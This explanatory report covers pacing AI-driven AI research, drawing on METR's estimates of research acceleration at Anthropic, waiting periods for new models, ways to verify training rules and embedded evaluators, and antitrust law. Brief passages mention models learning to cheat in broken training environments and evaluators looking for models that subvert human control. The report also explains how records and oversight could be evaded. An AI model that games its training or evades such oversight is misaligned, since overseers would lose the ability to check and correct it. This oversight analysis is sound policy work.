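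The need for compute can also weaken the loop, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments and training runs. Suppose that staff work takes 55 percent of the time needed to develop a model, and waiting takes the other 45 percent. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, the total falls to 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half the original time, so the pace roughly doubles. Even infinitely fast staff would only raise the pace to about 2.2 times the original. To speed up development further, AI would have to find ways to learn more from each experiment.

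This matters because employees' figures and outside estimates differ widely. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR estimated that AI had sped up the company as a whole only about twofold. If both are true, which is possible, and compute explains the difference as in the example, the loop may not go much further.

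### How strong is the loop now?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose account of how much AI speeds up its research has changed quickly. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had lowered its confidence in that judgement because some of its tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

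In its own 11-week investigation, from mid-August to late October, METR examined scores for unreleased models, data on compute and training methods, and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Its estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. METR said the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the rate had risen 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

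METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

There are good reasons to think the estimate may be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement on real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as a company's pace. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent more progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident and had changed its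 mind about bottlenecks several times.

Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He argued that publishing the causes could show other developers how to go faster.

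Code output is public but harder to interpret. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. A simplified version of this reasoning treats research output as the square root of the product of code and all other inputs. If code rises eightfold and the other inputs stay the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. If code matters less, so that output grows with its cube root, output doubles.

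The inference depends on a line of AI-written code being worth as much as a line a person wrote earlier. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", and considered Claude's code somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased output fourfold, though Anthropic thought the real number was a bit lower.

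Some sceptics doubt that there is a feedback loop at all. Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* points out that people invented important advances such as reasoning at the time of use and the software that connects models to tools. It accepts that automation helps but says this isn't self-improvement. That is a fair objection to calling today's work full recursive self-improvement, but human inventors can still be part of a feedback loop if each model makes them faster.

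Fist and Khan note, however, that as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration across the field. One explanation is that the fastest progress was in models the public couldn't use. METR's figure includes newer, unreleased models, which is why it is higher than the 1.7-fold acceleration that Anthropic had reported shortly before. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the strongest evidence for the loop comes from models that few outsiders can test.

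Even a firm estimate that the pace has doubled would not show that the loop is getting stronger, because a single improvement in research tools could double the pace and leave it there. In a strengthening loop, each new model would raise the pace further, and one year of data can hardly establish that. Forecasts therefore vary. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR model in which AI automates more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

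### What a waiting period costs

During a waiting period, the company continues its research with the previous model. What it loses is the difference in speed between the two. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days costs:

W × (1 − 1 ÷ s) days of work with the new model

Suppose the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. In 90 days without it, the company does the research it could have done in 60 days with it, so it loses 30 days.

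| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Loss from a 14-day wait | Loss from a 60-day wait | Loss from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore delays each model by only about a week if the loop is weak, as sceptics believe, and by much more if it is strong. This is an advantage over a fixed cap on compute, because lawmakers don't have to settle how strong the loop is before they adopt the rule.

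The table describes a single new model. If a company keeps producing better ones, a 90-day rule means that its researchers always work with AI at least 90 days behind its best. METR's estimates can be used to calculate roughly how much that would slow research today. If the pace of research doubled in a year and AI accounted for 80 percent of the gain, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8-fold. If that gain came steadily, using AI that is 90 days out of date would make research about 13 percent slower. Anthropic's 14-day rule would slow it by about 2 percent. At present, then, even the legal version is a mild measure, and Anthropic's own rule is more of a trial.

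In a strong loop, the delays accumulate. Suppose the first model in a series takes 180 days of research to build, each later model takes the same amount of research, and each model makes research twice as fast as its predecessor did. Ignoring the time spent on training itself, the models would be ready on these days:

| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 180 | 180 |
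| Second | 270 | 277 | 315 |
| Third | 315 | 329 | 405 |
| Fourth | 338 | 359 | 450 |
| Fifth | 349 | 377 | 495 |

With no wait, the company gets from the first model to the fifth in less than six months, and the last step takes 11 days. With a 90-day wait, it takes more than ten months, and the last step takes 45 days. A 14-day wait adds only four weeks in all. But even with the 90-day wait, the models arrive faster and faster, because each one eventually becomes available for research. The main reason for allowing an agency to extend the wait is that a fixed one can slow a runaway loop but can't stop it.

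This power to extend the wait also worries some critics. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, Freedom Bunker reports. An agency that could extend the wait indefinitely could keep a model out of research permanently. A law could limit each extension and require the agency to publish its reasons, but a strict limit would weaken the rule when it matters most.

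### Which models have to wait, and from when?

If the law makes only "much more capable" models wait, a company could avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If each was only slightly better than the last, the company could argue that none of them had to wait. The law could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the best one that has already completed its waiting period.

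The start of the waiting period also matters. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but developers save copies of a model during training, and an unfinished copy may already be a better researcher than the previous model. The rule would have to cover those copies and any further training after the wait. Otherwise a company could hold an early version for 90 days, improve it substantially and use it for AI research immediately.

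A model can contribute to its successor without doing any research. It might write training data, grade the successor's attempts in reinforcement learning or serve as the larger model in distillation. A ban that covered only research agents would still allow all of this, so the law would need to cover any use of the model's outputs to build a more capable one.

### Can safety research be exempt?

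Without an exemption, the waiting period would undermine its own purpose, since people need to use a new model to study it. The exemption could also give safety research a lead. If a new model makes research five times as fast, then during a 90-day wait safety researchers could do work that would take 450 days with the old model, while capability researchers did 90 days' worth. If the new model makes research only 1.1 times as fast, safety researchers could do 99 days' worth.

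Like a compute cap that covers only capability work, this limit would be hard to apply to research that serves both safety and capability. Repairing broken training environments may stop a model from learning to cheat, but it also makes the model better at the tasks. Better graders have both effects too. The Anthropic project in which models outperformed two researchers can also count as both safety and capability work. The models were studying an AI safety problem, and Fist and Khan cite the result as evidence that AI is getting better at AI research in general.

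The law could make relabelling harder by exempting only a short list of activities, such as testing the new model, looking for security flaws and building monitors. It could also prohibit the company from using the results to train a more capable model until the wait is over. The second rule seems more promising, because an inspector would not have to guess what the researchers intended. But some useful safety improvements would reach the next model later.

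### Ordinary coding help

The boundary is also hard to draw outside the exemption. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, and much of that code serves several purposes. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to make a data-processing program faster. The company may use the program for customer billing today and for preparing pretraining data next month. Deciding for each request whether the work advances a future model would be almost impossible.

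Restricting access to the model would be much easier than restricting the purposes it is used for. During the waiting period, only staff doing exempt work could use it, and everyone else at the company would keep the previous version. Something like this is already practical, since Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Access rules are cruder, and would deny the new model to accountants as well as researchers. That seems reasonable for 60 to 90 days in exchange for a clear rule.

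Access restrictions work less well for a ban or an approval rule, because these would be permanent. A company can give its accountants an older model for three months, but it won't keep its best coding model from its engineers forever. A ban or an approval rule would therefore have to distinguish between kinds of work.

### What would society give up?

Slowing AI research delays its benefits. Fist and Khan mention new cures for diseases and cheap robotic labour, and say that nobody should take a slowdown lightly. In the strong-loop example, a 90-day wait delays the fifth model and its benefits by nearly five months.

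The waiting period wouldn't stop customers such as hospitals and drug companies from using the new model immediately, if its developer considered it safe to release. Fist and Khan argue that limiting the automation of AI research for a time need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move people and compute into applying AI elsewhere. That shift is possible but wouldn't happen automatically, because a frontier developer waiting to use its new model for AI research can keep using the old one. Fist and Khan therefore want government incentives to redirect the resources.

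A rule that delayed a new model's use in internal research but allowed its sale would also narrow the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI available to everyone else. Fist and Khan worry that if progress accelerates, this gap will become large and could give companies an unhealthy amount of power. Selling the model would let rival developers use it in their own research, unless the waiting period applied to them too.

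Other critics think a waiting period restricts too little. AI safety experts quoted by Common Dreams say that Amodei's legislative proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argues that Anthropic's June essay understated how extraordinarily hard it will be to control recursive self-improvement. The criticism has some merit. A 90-day wait allows useful time to find out whether a new model is dangerous, but it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to act on the findings. Amodei's plan relies on testing requirements and capability thresholds for that.

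### Pacing by the danger of the research

Most AI-driven AI research could continue unchanged under the severe-risk thresholds that the Institute for Progress proposes. Any resources companies moved out of the riskiest research would go to safety research, protection against misuse and wider use of AI. Fist and Khan think agreed thresholds could appeal to both sides of the debate about AI improving AI, because people who expect no dangerous acceleration would expect the restrictions never to apply.

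In the meantime, they would prepare, for example by requiring more transparency about automated research and speeding up work on verification technology. These steps would be useful even if the risk turned out to be small. They also want to extend America's lead in AI so that it has more time to manage the risks, but this aim is harder to reconcile with pacing. A reader commenting on their article asked how the country could extend its lead without continuing to accelerate automated research.

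The AI Futures Project's definition of pacing would limit results instead. A company could automate as much of its research as it liked, provided it didn't reach the next level too soon. This avoids having to classify research, but a company with a very fast research loop could be one short training run away from breaking the limit.

Thresholds based on the speed of research have a different weakness, because a company may cross one before it has measured the acceleration properly. Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, concluded from the November report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, less than three months after the company had estimated in its own risk report that the speed-up was less than twofold.

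## Could inspectors inside a company check limits on training methods and AI-driven research?

From outside a data centre, a permitted training run and a forbidden one can look the same. Suppose a rule bars automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. A developer could break it by changing a few lines of code, and the run would still use the same chips in the same building and draw the same power. A waiting period is no easier to check from outside, because an agent that designs experiments for the next model can run on the same servers as one that answers customers' programming questions. The power meters and satellites that help to verify a compute cap are of little use here, so a verifier has to rely on the company's own records and staff.

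The company holds nearly all of this evidence and could alter it or withhold parts of it. The verifier therefore needs several kinds of records that are hard to fake and can be checked against each other.

### Re-running parts of a training run

The strongest evidence of whether a company followed rules on training methods would be a training transcript, a complete record of a training run. It contains the code, the data in the order the software used it, the random numbers, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals). A verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the result with the saved copy.

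The developer must not be able to rewrite the transcript afterwards, so each time it saves a checkpoint, it sends the verifier a hash, a short string calculated from the file. Changing a single parameter would change the hash, but nobody can work out the model's parameters from it. The verifier chooses which stretches of training to re-run only after receiving the hashes, so the developer can't prepare just those stretches in advance.

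The results rarely match to the last digit. Chips round off after each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order in which they add numbers, and the differences grow over a long computation. The verifier therefore has to accept a near match, which leaves some room for small violations.

All this would cost little compared with the run itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, one checkpoint takes up about 14 terabytes, including the extra numbers that the software needs to resume training. Saving one every 2.4 hours during a 100-day run would produce a thousand checkpoints. Storing them all at $20 per terabyte per month would cost nearly $300,000 a month, whereas renting 29,000 H100s for the run, at $2 an hour each, would cost about $140 million. Re-running 60 of the thousand stretches between checkpoints would take 6 percent of the original compute, which would cost about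 $8 million and take 1,000 chips almost six months.

Saving ten times as many checkpoints would make each stretch a tenth as long. Re-running 60 stretches would then take less than three weeks on the same chips, and if the same share of stretches were false, the verifier would be just as likely to catch at least one. The cost of storage would rise to nearly $3 million a month, unless the verifier chose each day which stretches to re-run and let the developer delete the other checkpoints.

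Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model's attempts depend partly on chance and on the responses of the tools it uses. But the verifier can check recorded attempts instead of regenerating them. It can feed an attempt to the saved checkpoint to check that the model could plausibly have written it, then run the declared grader to see whether it gives the same score.

This could settle whether a grader saw the model's reasoning, because the transcript includes the grader's inputs. The dates of the hashes would show whether the run stopped for tests on schedule. But a transcript lists only the training examples and doesn't record why the developer left others out. A verifier who suspected that someone had removed all the alarming reasoning would need to see the code that selected the data, or talk to someone who was there.

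Genuine transcripts also can't prove that the developer did no other training, no matter how many it provides. A verifier can require that every declared run start either from random numbers or from the end of another declared run, and that the model the company uses match the last checkpoint. These checks would expose a secret run whose parameters ended up in a declared model, but not a separate model that the company kept secret or a secret run that it did only to learn what works.

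To rule those out, the verifier has to account for all of the company's computing. A rule on method is much harder to check this way than a cap, because even a small run can break it. An undeclared RL run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 290 H100s for 100 days. Dean and Larsen think the error in compute logs could be brought down to 6 percent. At a company with a million H100s, an error of that size could hide about 200 such runs.

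### Records of AI-driven research

A waiting period leaves clearer records than the other possible limits on AI-driven research. A company that keeps a new model from its researchers for 90 days has to set permissions for who may use it, and its servers can log every request. The verifier compares the permissions and logs with the date training ended. Hashes can confirm that the model on the researchers' servers is the old one. These checks are weakest for safety work, which is exempt from the waiting period. People doing that work may use the new model, and a log of their requests doesn't show who later used the answers.

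Checking a ceiling on compute for AI agents that do research requires more detailed records. For each agent session, the verifier would want to know who or what started it, which model it used, what code it changed and which experiments it launched. The verifier could compare these records with accounts of how much compute each project used. If a tenth of the research chips ran experiments that no recorded person or agent had requested, some records would be missing.

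If a rule requires human approval of experiments, inspectors can use the approval records to catch some sham reviews. An employee who approved 400 experiments in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each, too little for a useful review. A slower reviewer who approved everything would be harder to catch.

The volume of material is a serious problem. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and had so much to analyse that they "had to heavily delegate" the work to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Their report described the agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Their investigation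 covered a single incident, while a verifier enforcing a permanent rule would have to cover all of a company's agents all year. The verifier would probably need AI to do that, preferably not the model under investigation.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The verifier could skip much of this reading if a single number measured how much of the research AI does. Anthropic published one in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Its R&D Automation Index sorts the company's AI research into levels according to Claude's role. At level AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise. By Anthropic's count, Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. This is compatible with METR's finding that AI still works mostly as an assistant at Anthropic, since the other 74 percent includes everything from light to heavy help.

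Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. That is a weakness, but a constant bias can't explain the rise. If the rating model had regularly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, the February figure could not have been below 1 percent. A bias that changed over time is more worrying. A newer model might judge the same work differently, or staff might have started to describe their projects differently.

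Outside evaluators could test for both by having one fixed model rate the work from both months and by rating a random sample themselves without seeing Claude's ratings. If the true share were 26 percent, a sample of 400 tasks would usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of it. At 20 minutes a task, rating the sample would take one person a little over three weeks.

Even with perfect ratings, the index would make a poor basis for a legal limit. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100 and the company adds 30 trivial tasks led by people. Claude's share falls to 20 percent, although Claude does as much as before. The share also doesn't measure speed, so it would stay at 26 percent if people and AI both did twice as much research. The index is more useful for deciding when evaluators should look more closely, and a rise of 25 points in six months is a good reason to.

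### Embedded evaluators and the banking model

Someone independent has to pick the stretches to re-run, read the logs and rate the samples. In Amodei's plan, this would be done by embedded evaluators, whom he calls the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would also report incidents and assess the training process as well as the finished models.

His precedent is banking in the United States, where federal examiners work for long periods at the largest banks, reading internal records and questioning staff. The law gives them this access, and their agencies can order a bank to change what it does. Evaluators at AI companies have no such powers and are there by invitation.

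The banking comparison also suggests that more than a handful of inspectors would be needed. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners backed by decades of established procedure. Access isn't enough by itself, either. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that its supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them in time.

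The team of six at Anthropic comes from METR. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

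OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Much of the detail about the other two assessors comes from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

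| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty (part of Accenture) | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Less access than METR, and weaker publication rights |
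| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Covert subversion by models | OpenAI approves which staff it may interview |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest RL run so far | One run; a broader second assessment is not yet settled |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | May not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

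### What the evaluators can see in practice

Altman promised access like an employee's, but several critics say that OpenAI's programme provides much less. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that their assignments are short and that they can't read the company's internal Slack messages. His most serious objection is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If he is right, the programme can't verify a pacing limit, even if its research proves useful.

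The material assessors get would be good enough for some checks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR can sample checkpoints and recorded attempts from the largest RL run, which is much of what a verifier would need to re-run parts of it. But METR's task there is to find misbehaviour by the model, not rule-breaking by the company.

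Anthropic's arrangement is nearly the reverse. METR may examine the company's practices but not its models' architecture, and the code that trains a model necessarily describes its architecture, so METR probably can't re-run any training. In October METR proposed broader access. According to Mother Jones, it said evaluators should ideally have the same access to the codebase, including the training code, as an employee who studies similar questions.

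Some evidence already suggests that inside access is worth having. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat that METR's study of how much AI speeds up the company's research was separate from the embedded programme and started well before it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, a conclusion that readers of the public risk report would have had little basis to reach.

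Still, METR depended on Anthropic for basic facts. The Indian Express quotes METR as explaining that Anthropic gave it codenames for the unreleased models that differ from the ones the company uses internally. This hardly matters for a study of research speed, but an evaluator checking whether a list of training runs was complete would need the internal names to match the list with the computing logs.

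### Interviews and whistleblowers

Records often make sense only to the people who wrote them. An engineer can tell an evaluator that a project labelled "safety" was meant to improve the next model, or that the important discussion took place in a channel the evaluator has never seen. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that staff "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She adds that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

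Apollo's terms show how a company can control such conversations without forbidding them. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

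These terms might be tolerable for research on models, where most of the evidence is in the data. They are poorly suited to checking whether the company has broken a rule, because an employee with something to report could not do so without the employer knowing.

Whistleblowing is the main protection against work that never enters the records. Suppose 20 people know about a forbidden project, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 2 percent, the overall chance falls to 33 percent. Automating the research also weakens whistleblowing, because fewer people need to know about the project. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, the overall chance is 23 percent even when each person is as willing to report as before.

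OpenAI recently gave its staff a reason to be afraid, whether or not it meant to. In October it fired three employees who, according to thezvi, had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened.

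Existing legal protection for staff who report violations has gaps. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, and breaking a promise to rival companies isn't in itself a breach of the act. A law on pacing could protect staff who report to embedded evaluators, and staff who report a breach of the limit.

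### Who pays, and who chooses?

Anthropic's conditions for its evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR comes closest to meeting these conditions. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

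Faculty is a more awkward choice. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and Faculty's parent company, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and Accenture does. Goodfire raises a different question, because thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

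An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on a company's money, but the company can still stop inviting it. So who chooses the evaluators may matter more than who pays them. If a public body collected a fee from every frontier developer and assigned the evaluators, no company could replace a team it disliked. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed part of this in June. It called for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding, but each developer would engage its own evaluator.

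### Keeping trade secrets

Companies have good reason to worry that an evaluator who learns why their training works so well could take that knowledge to a rival. Companies and evaluators have discussed safeguards that include having company staff watch the evaluators work and banning anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The ban seems reasonable if it applies to individuals rather than organisations, since METR has agreements with both companies. Having staff watch is more of a problem, because few employees will criticise their employer in front of an observer.

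The publication of reports has caused the most argument. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks cited by The Indian Express. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and it has since agreed that it can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, but METR may question them publicly.

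Redactions can nevertheless remove most of a report's key evidence, as they did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it listed what was missing as far as it could. Infobae reports that METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

How much an evaluator must reveal depends on the rule. To report that a company kept a waiting period, an evaluator needs to publish two dates and a statement about who had access, none of which would help a competitor. Compliance with a rule on training methods is harder to report, because publishing the evidence would reveal the method. The evaluator could publish only a verdict, but rivals that suspected cheating would want to see the reasons. The evaluator could instead give the full evidence to a regulator that must keep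 it confidential, as bank examiners do, but that would require a law. Under a voluntary agreement, rivals would have to trust an evaluator that the inspected company had chosen.

### Would rival states admit inspectors?

Rival states have accepted resident inspectors before. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked what left the plants but didn't read missile designs. A Chinese inspector checking the grader in an American training run would have to read the equivalent of a missile design, and neither government is likely to allow that access.

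Each state could instead have its own inspectors check its companies and share their conclusions, but it would then have to trust inspectors who answer to the other government. A neutral team would have the same access problem as a foreign one. The trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose is probably the most promising idea, but nobody has built one, and it would check only the training runs that states chose to declare.

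Whistleblowers would help less with an international agreement than they do with domestic rules. An employee in an authoritarian country would risk far more than losing a job, and telling a foreign government about a frontier model could be a crime even in a democracy. A waiting period would require the least intrusive inspections, but inspectors would still have to see which models a country's researchers were using. A government that used its best models for military research would have good reason to refuse that access.

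## Does competition law let rival companies agree on these limits?

Felstead points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defecting that would make a joint pause work would also help to prove an illegal agreement among competitors. As of late September 2026, no court had ruled on an agreement to slow AI. Older cases, including ones about petrol and car exhausts, suggest that the legal risk is serious for all three limits but greater for some than for others.

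### How American law judges agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court reads the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. Courts use two main tests to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement without weighing their benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight lists these as price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output. The leading case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). Large oil companies had bought surplus petrol from small refiners to stop prices from collapsing, and argued that they were only ending ruinous competition. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether the resulting prices were reasonable.

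The rule of reason applies to most other agreements. In *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. United States* (1918), a grain exchange had fixed the price of certain overnight trades by its members. The Supreme Court upheld the restriction after examining the market, the reasons for the rule and its effects. Courts now usually follow three steps, which the Court set out in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. If it does, the defendant must show a benefit to competition. If the defendant does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

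The doctrine of ancillary restraints exempts some agreements from the per se rule because they support a larger, lawful project. Judge William Howard Taft set it out in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898). He explained that someone who sells a business may promise not to compete with the buyer, because few people would buy it without that promise, but the promise must be no broader than the sale requires. The pipe makers in the case lost because they had no such project and had simply divided customers among themselves.

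A restriction on output can also escape the per se rule if competitors couldn't offer the product without some agreement. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) against output limits, but the Court applied the rule of reason there because college football teams have to agree on rules before they can play. It still struck down the limit on televised games. AI companies would struggle to use this exception, since they already sell models without a joint limit.

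For breaches of Section 1, prosecutors can seek fines of up to $100 million from a company and prison sentences of up to ten years for individuals, though they normally reserve criminal charges for blatant cases such as price fixing. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each company in the agreement may have to pay for the harm that all of them caused. If a court found that an agreement had made 20 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year, the loss would be $240 million, and one company could have to pay the full $720 million in damages. A friendly president can't remove this risk, because, as Felstead notes, decisions by federal prosecutors don't bind state attorneys general.

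### Why a safety motive may not save an agreement

The closest Supreme Court precedent for a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A defendant can argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition is harmful.

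A worthy purpose also failed as a defence in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). In 1983 about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who were paid up to $30 an hour to represent poor defendants, refused new cases until the city raised their pay. They argued that better pay would improve their clients' representation. The city gave in, but the Court held that the boycott was per se illegal whatever its purpose.

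Both rulings are settled law, but applying them to AI is an inference. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. This doesn't fully distinguish AI from the engineers' case, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. A better distinction is that a pacing agreement would restrict the dangerous activity directly, whereas the engineers restricted bidding in the hope that safer work would follow.

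Even so, the companies would have to argue in court that competition in their industry had become too dangerous, much as the engineers did. Holland & Knight think a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a "naked" restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict production.

### What happened when carmakers agreed on pollution controls

Two cases about car exhausts resemble an agreement to slow AI more than any case about prices does, because both concerned agreements on how fast or how far to improve a technology.

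In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association. The companies had presented their cooperation on pollution controls, which included sharing patents for free, as a joint effort against smog. The government alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing the equipment. It said they had agreed not to install any new device before a common date and to tell California that exhaust controls couldn't be ready before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

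The companies settled later that year without admitting guilt or paying a fine. Their consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, prohibited them from agreeing to hold back pollution equipment and from exchanging confidential information about it. The case shows that prosecutors were willing to treat an agreed delay in technology as an antitrust offence, even when the companies described their cooperation as a public service. But because it never went to trial, the decree doesn't establish that such an agreement is per se illegal.

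Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had broken this rule between 2009 and 2014. Their engineers met regularly to discuss AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and each let the others know that it wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required.

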